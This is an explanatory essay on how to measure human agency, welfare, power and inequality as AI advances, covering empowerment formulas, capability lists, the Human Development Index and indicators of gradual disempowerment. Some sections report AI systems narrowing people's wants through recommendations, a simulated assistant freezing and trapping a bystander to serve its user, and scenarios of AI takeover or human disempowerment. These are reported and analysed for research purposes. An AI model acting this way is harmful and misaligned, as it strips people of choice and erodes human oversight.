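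People might not notice that they have lost control, because feeling in control is different from being in control. Psychologists call the feeling the sense of agency. On one leading theory, it arises when what happens matches what the brain predicted. Comparing the two is a good way for people to tell whether somebody else moved their arm, but not whether somebody else made them want to move it.

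The forum summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* describes a simulation of how wants could narrow. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. At each step, an AI system recommends an action and slightly raises that action's value. This effect is 1/200 as strong as the random changes in value that happen anyway. By the end of 10,000 steps, the person chooses one action almost every time, and earns much more reward than without the AI. The result is much the same when the AI keeps working from a fixed record of the person's original values.

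The drift comes from a feedback loop that the researchers built into the model, so the simulation is weak evidence about real people. But it is a useful test of the measures. The person earned more reward, so a welfare measure based on satisfaction would show an improvement. All four actions were still available, so a measure based on the number of options would still be 2 bits. Neither measure would detect that the person's wants had narrowed.

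Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems should score human agency separately from everything else. Their formula values each of a person's goals by how much it would contribute to a good life and how able the person is to achieve it, then adds up these values. If an action lowers a goal's value, the formula multiplies the goal's remaining value by a penalty weight, so that gains elsewhere can't easily make up for the loss.

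Suppose a person has two goals worth 5 each, for a total of 10, and an action would raise one to 8 and lower the other to 3. The unweighted total would rise to 11. Counting the reduced goal at half its value gives a score of 8 + 1.5 = 9.5, which is below 10, so the system should not take the action. However, the formula fails when a goal loses all its value. If an action raised the first goal to 11 and lowered the second to 0, the weight would have no effect, and the system would approve the action with a score of 11. A penalty based on how much value the goal had lost would fix this.

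A commenter on the forum summary objects that no separate score is needed, because people value having several good options and an AI that learned human values would learn this too. The reply is that human values are flexible and biology sets no firm limit on how far they can shrink. The commenter is right about an AI that learns what people value without changing it. But an AI that changes people's values as it learns them may eventually learn that they no longer care about having options.

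### Lives that a count of options barely registers

A newborn baby or a person with advanced dementia can bring about almost nothing on purpose, so each has close to 0 bits of power whether they are fed and comforted or left in pain. A hen in a yard has more options than a hen in a cage, so counting options would capture some of the difference between their lives, but not the harm from an illness that hurt a hen without limiting what it could do. If digital minds can suffer, one that could do only a single task might have a terrible existence, but its power would be 0 bits however it felt.

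Researchers can calculate up to 1 bit of empowerment for a spin in a physicist's grid, even though a spin has no welfare. So something can score high without having a life that can go well. The score also doesn't have to change when a person's life goes very badly.

A defender could reply that neglecting babies now would lower the score later, because a long-term measure includes the options they will have as adults. This reply works for a healthy baby but not for one who will die within a week, and surely that baby's pain matters too. Giving options more weight would not help, because this baby has none.

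### Capabilities

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum offer a way to value options without ignoring how people live. In their capability approach, a functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in politics. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve functionings that the person has reason to value. Money is only a means to capabilities, and people differ in what they can do with it. A wheelchair user may need far more money than a neighbour to get around the same town.

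We need to consider both functionings and capabilities. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may be equally undernourished, and so have the same functioning in that respect, but only the first could eat. Considering only capabilities would miss the welfare of a dying baby, who can't make choices but can still be in pain or free from it. For this reason, Nussbaum thinks governments should generally give adults capabilities and let them decide whether to use them, but should make sure that children are healthy and educated. Health and education also give children more capabilities later.

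Counting only the options people have reason to value answers much of the welfare objection, but it gives up neutrality. The option of being beheaded at dawn adds nothing to a person's capabilities, because they have no reason to value it. But somebody has to make that judgment, and the argument for simply counting options was that it required few such judgments.

Nussbaum makes the judgment openly, with a list of ten central capabilities:

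- a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes safety from violence
- the use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotions, including love and grief
- practical reason, meaning the ability to form and examine one's own idea of a good life
- affiliation with other people
- a relationship with other species and nature
- play
- control over one's environment, both political and material

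In her view, a decent political order must bring everyone up to a minimum level of all ten, and plenty of one can't make up for too little of another. She would therefore need to know much more about Guarded and Hazardous than their scores. Guarded fails if its people are healthy but have no say in their government, and Hazardous fails if its people can vote but often die young, so the approach doesn't have to favour either.

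Sen refuses to endorse a fixed list of capabilities because he thinks the right capabilities and weights depend on the purpose, and that each society should settle them through public reasoning. Nussbaum accepts that her list is open to revision, but argues that praising freedom in general is too vague, since a factory's freedom to pollute is also a freedom. Adaptive preferences also support her case, because public debate may never put education on the list in a society that has taught women not to want it.

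The same could happen if AI systems had already narrowed what people wanted before the debate began. Mitelut and colleagues, who relate their idea of agency to Sen and Nussbaum's approach, suggest starting with an existing list, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and having AI systems check their recommendations against it before making them. That would be a sensible minimum, and many courts have experience interpreting such rights. But the Declaration dates from 1948, and although it protects freedom of thought, its drafters had little reason to consider whether a helpful machine might gradually narrow what people want.

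## Whose options, welfare and resources should count for how much?

Nussbaum's minimum applies to each person separately, so one person's plenty can't make up for another's poverty, as it can in a total or average. In the invented future called Concentrated, one person has 24 bits of power and the other three have no choice at all, yet total power is higher than in Open, where everyone has 4 bits. Average welfare is also higher in Concentrated, 6.25 compared with 6, because one person has a welfare of 10 and the others have 5 each.

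Many people would find this ranking unfair. Adding up welfare treats one person's gain as full compensation for someone else's equal loss, although the person who loses receives nothing. A defender of totals can reply that money usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so anyone who wants the highest total welfare already has a reason to share money. That is a good reply about money, but it doesn't answer the objection to Concentrated, where the scores measure welfare itself.

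### Giving priority to the worse off

People can object to Concentrated for two reasons. Egalitarians think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and they don't object to inequality itself. Derek Parfit, who named the priority view, compared being worse off to living high on a mountain, where people find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

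These views disagree when inequality disappears without helping anyone. Suppose the best-off person in Concentrated fell from 10 to 5 and nobody gained. An egalitarian has to call this an improvement in one respect, which many people find absurd. Parfit called this the levelling down objection. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, he writes that it has considerable force but isn't decisive. A prioritarian avoids the objection because they see the change as simply a loss.

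The economist Anthony Atkinson published a formula in 1970 that can express this kind of priority. Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017), in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*, explain it for incomes, but it also works for welfare. It finds the level x̄ that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it:

x̄ = (average of x^(1 − ε))^(1/(1 − ε))

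Here x is each person's level and ε (epsilon) is the degree of inequality aversion. When ε is 0, x̄ is the ordinary average. When ε is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so *The Atkinson Inequality Measure and Inequality Aversion* (2019) gives the geometric mean for that case. For four people, this is the fourth root of the product of their scores, which for Concentrated is the fourth root of 10 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 5.95.

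| Future | Average welfare | Geometric mean of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 9 | 9 |
| Open | 6 | 6 |
| Concentrated | 6.25 | 5.95 |
| Hazardous | 3 | 3 |

Open now ranks above Concentrated. Atkinson also used the gap between the average and x̄, here about 5% of the average, as an index of inequality. If the best-off person fell to 5, the index would drop to zero, but x̄ would also drop, from 5.95 to 5. Levelling down would therefore count as progress if we tracked only the index, but not if we ranked futures by x̄.

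Open ranks above Concentrated only if ε is more than about 0.8. To find out how much people care about inequality, the economist Arthur Okun imagined taking $4,000 from a family with $45,000 and carrying it in a leaky bucket to four families with $5,000 each. The leak stands for administrative costs and weaker incentives to work. Okun would have accepted a loss of up to 60%, which implies an ε of about 0.43. If ε is 1, a small transfer of welfare from the best-off person in Concentrated to one of the others would be worthwhile even if nearly half of it leaked away.

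Gaspar and colleagues report that surveys usually find values of ε between 0.2 and 2. But in a study of 3,000 Finnish adults, the result depended heavily on the question. Their answers about a leaky bucket implied a median ε below 0.5, which would put Concentrated ahead. When the same people chose between whole income distributions, most picked the most equal one, and the median was 3 or more. Both questions were about income, and people presumably dislike income inequality partly because poor people need the money more. Their aversion to inequality in welfare may therefore be lower.

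The geometric mean also requires a meaningful zero. If everyone in both futures scored 4 points more, on a scale with no upper limit, Open would score 10 and Concentrated about 10.05, so the order would reverse again. A prioritarian can accept this if the 4 points are a real improvement, because the worst-off people would then be doing fairly well. But if researchers only moved the zero, the ranking should not change. The geometric mean also falls to zero if a single person's welfare is zero, and it doesn't work for lives with negative welfare.

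In *Relative Priority*, Buchak defends a position between the two views. She gives people more weight because they are worse off than others, but denies that inequality is bad in itself. A simple rule of this kind could give the four people weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, starting with the worst off. Open would then score 6 and Concentrated 5.5. Adding 4 points to everyone would raise both scores by 4 and leave their order unchanged.

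### Counting power with more weight on the powerless

Adding up bits already favours spreading options across people to some extent. Someone with one goal gains one bit from a second goal, while someone with 8 million goals needs another 8 million to gain one bit. Ranking futures by total bits is the same as ranking them by the geometric mean of the number of goals each person has. But 24 doublings for one person still outweigh 4 doublings for each of four people.

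Heitzig and Potham therefore give extra weight to people with little power. Their measure of everyone's present power, P, starts from each person's power in bits, I. They derive the formula from a list of axioms, of which these do most of the work:

- P depends on how much power people have and not on who has it, and it rises whenever anyone gains power. If someone has the same power in two states, that person makes no difference to which state ranks higher. Together with continuity, these conditions mean that P must come from a sum, in which some function f of each person's bits is added to the others.
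- Adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged. So f(I) must approach zero as I grows.
- Delaying everybody's goals equally does not change the ranking. A delay multiplies all capabilities by the same factor, which takes the same number of bits from each person. Only a straight line or an exponential curve keeps the ranking the same after such a shift.
- Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, as long as the first does not end up with less than the second. This rules out the straight line, which would amount to adding up bits, and leaves f(I) = −2^(−ξI), apart from a constant multiplier.
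- If there is only one person, power in two unrelated parts of life adds up. This requires a logarithm around the sum.

The result is:

P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξI))

The positive number ξ (xi) sets the degree of inequality aversion. When ξ is 1, the four futures score as follows.

| Future | Sum of 2^(−I) | P |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | −1 |
| Open | 4 × 1/16 = 0.25 | 2 |
| Concentrated | 3 × 1 + almost 0 = 3 | −1.58 |
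| Hazardous | 4 × 1/32 = 0.125 | 3 |

Concentrated falls from first place to last. The powerful person's 24 bits make almost no difference, while each of the other three people adds 1 to the sum. A negative score doesn't mean that a future is worse than nothing, since four people with 2 bits each would score 0. For these four futures, ranking by P with ξ = 1 gives the same order as applying Atkinson's formula to the number of goals with ε = 2. By that standard, Concentrated is only as good as a world in which everyone could attain one and a third goals.

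Even slight inequality aversion changes the order. Concentrated ranks first only if ξ is below about 0.03, and last if ξ is above about 0.42. But P does not address the welfare objection, so Hazardous replaces Concentrated in first place.

Heitzig and Potham also prove that if one person falls from 1 bit of power to 0, P falls no matter how much power k other people who also start with 1 bit gain, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Before the change, the k + 1 people contribute (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ) to the sum. Afterwards, the person with 0 bits contributes 1 and the others contribute a positive amount. So the sum rises whenever (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ) is at most 1, and a higher sum means a lower P.

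With ξ at 1, this protects a person against the gains of only one other person. Two others could outweigh the loss if each went from two goals to eight, because the sum would fall from 1.5 to 1.25. Protecting one person in Guarded against gains by the other three requires a ξ of at least 2, and protecting one person against gains by 8 billion others would require about 33. At that level, P would depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power. Heitzig and Potham grant that such strong inequality aversion may seem extreme, but defend it with the idea that everyone has some minimal rights.

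Unfortunately, the same protection applies to every bit, including ones that hardly matter. With ξ at 1, if someone falls from 21 bits to 20 (from about two million options to one million), no gain by another person who starts at 21 bits can make up for it. This follows from the axiom about delays, under which only differences in bits can affect the ranking. A right to some minimum of choice would treat the loss of someone's only choice very differently from the loss of one bit out of 21.

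Equal shares of resources don't always give the highest P either. Suppose ξ is 1 and each of 10 units of money gives a person 1 bit. Splitting the money equally between two people gives a P of 4, and giving it all to one of them gives a P of almost 0. But suppose the resource is a medicine that gives a person 10 bits, and only works in a full dose of 10 units. Splitting it helps neither person and gives a P of −1, while giving it all to one of them again gives a P of almost 0, so the robot would do that. That seems right, though it leaves open who should get the medicine.

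### Adding up time and chance

The robot must also compare courses of events in which power changes. Heitzig and Potham apply nearly the same formula twice more, first to the moments in one course of events and then to the possible courses:

T = −log₂ (sum over moments of γ^delay × 2^(−ηP))

L = −log₂ (expected value of 2^(−ρT))

T scores one course of events, and L is the long-term power that the robot tries to increase. The discount factor γ gives later moments less weight. The numbers η (eta) and ρ (rho) set how strongly the formulas penalise both fluctuations over time and uncertainty about the future.

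These examples set η and ρ to 1 and ignore discounting. Two moments that each have a P of 2 give a T of 1. If P is instead 0 at the first moment and 4 at the second, the average is the same but T falls to about −0.09. Chance has the same effect. For a single moment, a coin toss between Hazardous and Concentrated has an L of about −0.64, well below their average P of 0.71.

The order of these steps matters. Because Heitzig and Potham combine people first, P is the same whoever holds the power at a given moment. If two people take turns at having 4 bits while the other has 0, T is the same as if one of them had 4 bits throughout. An alternative in their appendix first works out each person's lifetime power and then combines people. With ξ at 2, it gives taking turns a score of about −1.2 and permanent rule −2.0, which fits the common view that rotation in office is fairer. The main version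 can reflect this difference only to the extent that people who will soon hold office already count as more capable. Heitzig and Potham prefer the main version partly because it gives a score for each generation and is easier to compute.

### When people are added or removed

Every person adds a positive amount to the sum inside P, so every extra person lowers the score. Open scores 2 with four people and 1 with eight, although everybody has 4 bits in both cases. An empty world would have an infinite score. If dead people dropped out of the sum, a robot could raise Concentrated's score from −1.58 to 24 by killing the three people with no power.

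Heitzig and Potham's examples avoid this by keeping the set of people fixed. They acknowledge that population ethics will become an issue in very large settings, but don't resolve it. One repair is to keep everyone who dies in the sum at 0 bits, so that killing people never raises T. The same repair is needed for time, because each extra moment also lowers T. Without it, a history that ended early could score higher than a longer one that went equally well.

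Even with that repair, a robot would still treat the birth of a child with 4 bits as a loss. Averaging the terms instead of adding them would solve this case, since Open would score 4 with any number of people. But the average rises when people with below-average power are never born, and average welfare has a similar problem. Averaging also violates the axiom that adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing. So P can rank futures that contain the same people, but we need a separate rule for how many people there should be.

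### The person whom the assistant isn't serving

Most AI assistants serve one user at a time, and their actions may unintentionally take options away from other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tests this in a simulated 5 × 5 grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, which reappears elsewhere after they reach it. Boxes can block both of them, and the assistant learns to help the user.

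The researchers measure the bystander's empowerment by how much information the bystander's moves carry about the position reached three steps later. They add this up over time and compare the trained assistant with one that acts at random:

Disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with the random assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

The bystander is disempowered if the difference is positive. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained the assistants either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it.

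| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment when it raises the user's empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment when it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The harm took several forms. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal itself. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there. In the 96% condition, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby. The researchers suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise interfering with the user's goal. The assistant that raised the user's empowerment had less reason to do this, because its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

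These percentages measure how often bystanders lost empowerment, but not how much they lost. Any loss counts, so an assistant that affected bystanders at random would disempower them about half the time. The figures near 50% are therefore weak evidence of a general tendency to harm. The 96% figure is much stronger evidence, as is the difference between 27% and 96% on the same layouts, which shows that the rate depends heavily on the assistant's objective. The setting is also artificial, since the layouts start the user where boxes can trap them, and the bystander never learns to resist.

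The researchers then trained an assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment. They used 110 new layouts, in which people had to fetch a key before they could enter their goal. In 106 of these, the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders also reached their goals more often, but users reached theirs significantly less often.

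That loss isn't necessarily a failure, since some of the user's earlier success left the bystander worse off. But people may not want to buy an assistant that helps strangers as much as it helps them. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the assistant helps its user freely as long as its actions don't reduce everyone's long-term power. The joint objective also gave both people equal weight regardless of how much power each had. P would give more weight to whoever had less, which may well be a bystander trapped in a corner.

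### Who will own the wealth?

People's options also depend on what they own, and advanced AI could make ownership much more important. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that the US coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

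Trammell and Patel argue that incomes could become about as unequal as ownership. In the past, the rich couldn't keep pulling ahead just by accumulating capital. More capital meant lower returns and higher wages, because extra hammers are less useful when there aren't enough hands to hold them. If robots can do all the work, extra capital stays useful and nearly all income goes to its owners. Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same returns, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

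Inequality could rise further, because the rich tend to save more and have access to better investments. Private companies, which small investors usually can't buy into, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. The poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which are of little use for building robots. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported equipment with plentiful labour. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

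This argument is about full automation. Trammell and Patel accept that workers' share of income could even rise if people remain necessary for some important goods and services. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) points out that the argument combines several separate issues, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax on capital.

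A Gini coefficient also doesn't show how the poorest people live. If the economy grew enough, they could be richer than today's middle class even with a coefficient of 0.95, and a prioritarian would then worry much less about the gap. But growth can't give everyone the most beautiful beach in the world or the most influence over a government. For goods like these, what matters is how much people have compared with others.

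In 2026, American politicians and companies began to discuss giving the public a share in AI companies. OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April, and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in June for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to Mint's *Trump's AI wealth plan*, President Trump also favoured some form of public ownership, and people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%. Diamandis (2026), in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, reports that Anthropic announced a fund in October with 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. He calculates that this fund and a gift of SpaceX shares to American children would together be worth about two days of the country's pay.

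Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Even a generous American fund would leave out most of the world's population. If catch-up growth ends, people in poor countries will need a share more than Americans do, but they can't vote in American elections.

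### Who will hold political power?

A share of the profits doesn't necessarily give people any say. In Concentrated, the three people with no choice could receive generous payments every year and still have 0 bits. Sanders wants his fund to have control as well as income. He said public ownership would "block oligarch decisions that harm the American people", according to Financial Express' *50% tax on AI companies?* (2026). But the federal government would hold the shares, so the plan would take power from a few company owners and give some of it to whoever runs the government. Whether that spreads power depends on how well voters, courts and legislators can restrain the government.

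Advanced AI may weaken those restraints. In Forethought's list of proposals, MacAskill warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once neither the economy nor the army needs human labour. Workers could no longer gain much by striking, and soldiers could no longer stop a coup by refusing to take part. He adds that a company or country that controlled superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government. The company's board would decide which instructions the AI obeyed, and would make the final decision wherever the AI's written principles were unclear.

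MacAskill therefore prefers a project run by several countries, or by one country that divides power among many organisations. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are essential to the chip supply chain and could use that bargaining power to demand a say. Citizens could also have AI advisers to help them protect their share of power. He admits that some such measures could feed an arms race.

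Formulas based on individual power don't measure the influence people have as a group well. One vote almost never changes the result of a national election, so it adds almost nothing to a voter's power in bits, even though a majority can remove a government. By this measure, citizens who lost the right to vote would lose very little power. Heitzig and Potham mention that the robot could also calculate the power of groups to attain shared goals. That would help, but the number of possible groups doubles with each extra person, so somebody would have to decide which ones to include.

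### People who are not yet born

Future people have no votes or shares today, and Heitzig and Potham's formula also gives them less weight. One of their axioms is that moving power to an earlier time is an improvement, which requires a discount factor below 1. At 0.99 a year, a moment a century from now has 37% of the weight of the present, and a moment a thousand years from now has about 1/23,000. A robot following the formula might therefore accept a severe loss of human power in the distant future for a modest gain today.

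The unreliability of predictions about the distant future is a practical reason to discount, but the formula already includes probabilities, so discounting for uncertainty as well may count it twice. It is hard to see why a person's date of birth should matter in itself. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the difference in weight between people born earlier and later but doesn't remove it.

How much future people own could also depend on the family they are born into. Trammell and Patel expect that, without redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs. In the past, wars and heirs who overspent broke up large fortunes, but better control over inheritance, or owners who never die, could prevent this.

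Laws raise a similar question of fairness. Jefferson thought laws should expire because each generation is entitled to make its own, even if the old ones are good. He wrote that enforcing a law past its expiry date was "an act of force and not of right".

### Do the options of AI systems count?

Heitzig and Potham count only human power, so the robot's own options matter only as far as they affect people. This is reasonable if the robot is a tool, but it would be unfair to a robot with interests of its own.

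If P included AI systems, a very powerful one would hardly change the score, because its term in the sum would be close to zero. But a trillion AI systems with 0 bits each would add a trillion to the sum, while 8 billion humans with 4 bits each would add only half a billion. A robot that maximised P would then work almost entirely for the AI systems. If those systems felt nothing and wanted nothing, humans would lose a great deal for nobody's benefit.

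Counting welfare would avoid this problem if the AI systems had no welfare, but people would still have to decide which systems had it. Giving each mind an equal share would raise another problem, because an AI system that could copy itself could multiply its share. Humans can also increase their share of votes by having children, but far more slowly.

MacAskill discusses two more limited kinds of rights. Welfare rights would require people to treat AI systems well. Economic rights would let the systems own themselves and receive pay for their work. He argues that both would give AI systems less reason to try to take over, and that people could grant them without being sure that the systems have moral status. Both would also make AI more expensive, so a country that granted them could fall behind if its rivals did not.

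The two kinds of rights would affect humans very differently. Good treatment might cost relatively little and would leave humans in control of most resources. But if AI systems did nearly all the work and kept their pay, a large part of the world's income would go to them, leaving much less for shareholders or a public fund. That could be fair if AI systems had interests like ours, but if they didn't, people would have given up most of their wealth, and the options it gave them, to machines that gained nothing from it.

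## Which of these measures can be taken from data today?

The United Nations and AI companies collect data on how people live, how much control they feel they have and how they use AI. Nobody can collect data about the long-run future, and most measures proposed for it are hard to apply even to the present. No statistical agency can record what share of the best achievable value the world is on course to reach, and Heitzig and Potham have calculated power in bits only for small models.

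An indicator of this kind is more useful for judging long-run outcomes if it measures what its name suggests, moves early enough for people to act, and gives some evidence about whether a change is permanent. A count of successful coups, for example, would be accurate, but it would rise only after somebody had taken power.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index since 1990. Hsu, Tapia and colleagues (2026), in *Human Development in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, quote the original definition of human development as "a process of enlarging people's choices". The index is therefore an attempt to track something like the capabilities Sen and Nussbaum wrote about, using data most countries already have.

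It combines health, education and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set a minimum and a maximum for each indicator, and convert a country's figure to a number between 0 and 1:

Index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The table works this out for Benin in 2023.

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum | Benin | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years | 60.8 years | 0.628 |
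| Schooling a child can expect | 0 years | 18 years | 10.4 years | 0.578 |
| Schooling the average adult has had | 0 years | 15 years | 3.2 years | 0.213 |
| National income per person | $100 | $75,000 | $3,806 | 0.550 |

The two schooling figures average 0.396. For income, UNDP applies the formula to logarithms, because an extra dollar expands a poor person's capabilities more than a rich person's. Every doubling of income therefore adds the same amount, about 0.105. The final score is the geometric mean of the three dimensions:

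HDI = (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515

UNDP counts any score below 0.550 as low human development and any score of 0.800 or more as very high.

These indicators describe present living conditions fairly well, but their maximum values make the index a poor measure of a much richer world. Income above $75,000 adds nothing to the score, and nine countries were above that level in 2023. Life expectancy is capped at 85, which Hong Kong, Monaco and San Marino have exceeded. If advanced AI made everyone healthy, educated and rich, all countries would score close to 1, however different their futures were in other respects.

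The index also leaves out political power. In Concentrated, the invented future in which one person has nearly all the options, the other three could live to 85, study for 18 years and receive $75,000 a year. Their society would get a perfect score even though these three had no choice about anything important.

UNDP publishes a second version that accounts for inequality. It multiplies each dimension by 1 − A, where A is Atkinson's inequality index with ε = 1. For Nepal in 2023, A was 0.150 for life expectancy, 0.398 for schooling and 0.319 for income. Together these reduced the country's score from 0.622 to 0.437, a loss of about 30%. Hsu and colleagues put the loss for the world at 22%.

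This version would still not lower the score for Concentrated, because everybody there could have the same health, schooling and income. UNDP also can't tell, even today, whether the same people do badly on all three, because it takes the data on each from different sources. Suppose the same tenth of one country's population is sick, uneducated and poor, while in another country three different tenths each have one of these problems. The two countries could have the same score, though most people would think the first was more unjust.

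### A slowdown during the AI boom

The index has nearly stopped rising. UNDP's *A matter of choice* (2025) projected the smallest increase since 1990, apart from the pandemic years. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) found that the global score rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020. At the current pace, the world will reach the "very high" threshold around 2060 instead of around 2030.

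Human development progress slowed while the world economy grew at its usual rate of about 2.3% a year. According to Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low* (2026), gains in life expectancy slowed, and expected schooling fell in nearly a third of countries. Conflict, food shortages and a volatile climate have held back recovery from the pandemic. The slowdown coincided with rapid progress in AI, so technical progress and economic growth need not quickly lengthen people's lives or improve their education. The timing doesn't show that AI caused the slowdown.

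The 30-year delay is weak evidence of what will happen by 2060. It comes from extending a straight line, and a small change in the slope has a large effect. A gap of 0.03 would close in six years at 0.005 a year, but would take 30 years at 0.001. In the 2025 report, the trend since 2021 implied a delay of a few years, while the most recent annual rise implied a delay of decades. Neither projection accounts for a technology that could cure major diseases or put most people out of work.

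UNDP has one index that accounts for some harm to later generations, by lowering a country's score for its carbon emissions and for the raw material it uses per person. Hsu and colleagues report that this adjustment reduces the global score by about 10%. The adjustment is sensible, but it would not lower a country's score if its government handed permanent control to AI systems.

### Asking people how much control they have

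For its 2025 report, *A matter of choice*, UNDP also surveyed more than 21,000 people about AI between November 2024 and January 2025. The survey had 19 questions and covered 21 countries, which together have 63% of the world's population. Interviewers telephoned randomly chosen people in 19 of the countries, and respondents in Germany and the United States answered online. UNDP's slides on the report list about 1,000 respondents for each country, from Fiji to China. A random sample of that size can estimate a national percentage to within about three points.

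About a fifth of respondents had recently used AI for education, health or work. Around two thirds of respondents in countries with low, medium or high human development expected to use it for these purposes within a year, compared with 46% in countries with very high human development. 61% expected AI to enhance their work, and 51% expected it to automate some of that work. Only 13% thought AI could lead to job losses, according to a summary by the research institute IISD (2025).

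Survey respondents also reported how much control they felt they had over their lives, and how much they expected to have in five years as AI became a bigger part of everyday life. UNDP compared the share who reported high control now with the share who expected it in five years. If 60% of a group reported high control now and 50% expected it in five years, the change would be −10 points. Older people expected to lose more control than younger people did.

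That result is hard to interpret because a 75-year-old may expect to have less control at 80 due to poor health, whatever happens with AI. Interviewers could have separated the expected effects of health and AI by asking some people to imagine the next five years without more AI. The answers also describe only how much control people feel they have.

The question is still worth repeating, because people may notice a loss of control at work or in dealing with officials before any economic statistic reflects it. UNDP could ask it again around 2030 to check whether people had lost as much control as they expected, but the answers wouldn't show whether they could get it back.

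### Life satisfaction and wellbeing-years

Surveys can measure welfare more directly by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Some economists convert the answers into wellbeing-years, each equal to one point on the scale for one person for one year. A programme that made 1,000 people half a point more satisfied for two years would produce 1,000 wellbeing-years. Economists can use this unit to compare a new clinic with a new park without first deciding how much health and beauty are each worth.

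Satisfaction can also change quickly enough to give a warning. UNDP reports that younger and older people used to be more satisfied than people around 50, and that this was one of the most reliable patterns in the field. Then, 10 to 15 years ago, young people's satisfaction began to fall sharply in some countries. In a separate survey of internet users between 2020 and 2024, young adults had the worst mental wellbeing of any age group. Researchers could detect this problem without having predicted it, but they can't identify its cause from the surveys. The decline coincided with the spread of smartphones, but UNDP describes the picture as complex. If AI companions made people unhappy, researchers would have the same difficulty identifying the cause.

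Comparisons become less reliable over long periods, because people judge their lives against the lives they know. Someone in 2126 might give a 7 to a life that almost anyone today would call a 10. The average rating could then stay at 7 for a century while lives improved greatly. Researchers can partly correct for this by describing a few imaginary lives and asking people to rate those too. If later generations give the same descriptions lower ratings, their standards have risen. This works less well when lives have changed so much that the old descriptions no longer make sense.

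Adding up wellbeing-years also requires knowing how long a situation will last. Suppose the welfare scores in the invented futures were survey answers. The four people in Guarded would add 36 wellbeing-years each year, and the four in Open would add 24. Over 60 years, Guarded would total 2,160 and Open 1,440. But if a catastrophe killed everyone in Guarded after 30 years, its total would be 1,080. A survey in the first year would give the same result whether or not the catastrophe came later.

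The total also depends on who can answer. Surveys leave out babies and animals because they can't fill in a questionnaire. A chatbot can, but its developers have trained it to answer in certain ways, so a cheerful reply is weak evidence that it has any welfare at all. If most future minds were digital, a survey of humans would cover only a minority of the population, and nobody yet has a good way to measure the welfare of the rest.

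### Signs of gradual disempowerment

Human influence needs its own indicator, separate from measures of how well people live. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace them in more roles. Companies and governments that need people less would have less reason to serve them. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, so there might be no single event to alert people.

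Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators but do not measure them. The table applies the three tests to five of these indicators and to labour's share of income, the part of national income that goes to workers.

| Indicator | Does it measure human influence? | Would it move early? | Is it evidence about permanence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes | Partly, because a person may approve whatever the AI recommends | Yes, if companies report it honestly | No, because managers may be able to take the decisions back |
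| Money that AI systems spend without supervision | Fairly well, for control over resources | Yes | Only if people can't cancel the spending |
| Share of popular books, music and videos that people make | Partly, because people may still choose and direct what AI makes | Yes | No |
| Complexity of new laws | Weakly, because laws can be hard to understand for other reasons | Probably not | No |
| Use of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces | Partly, because an adviser has less influence than a commander | Yes | Only if officials could not work without it |
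| Labour's share of income | Partly, because it reflects workers' bargaining power but not their votes | Possibly not | No |

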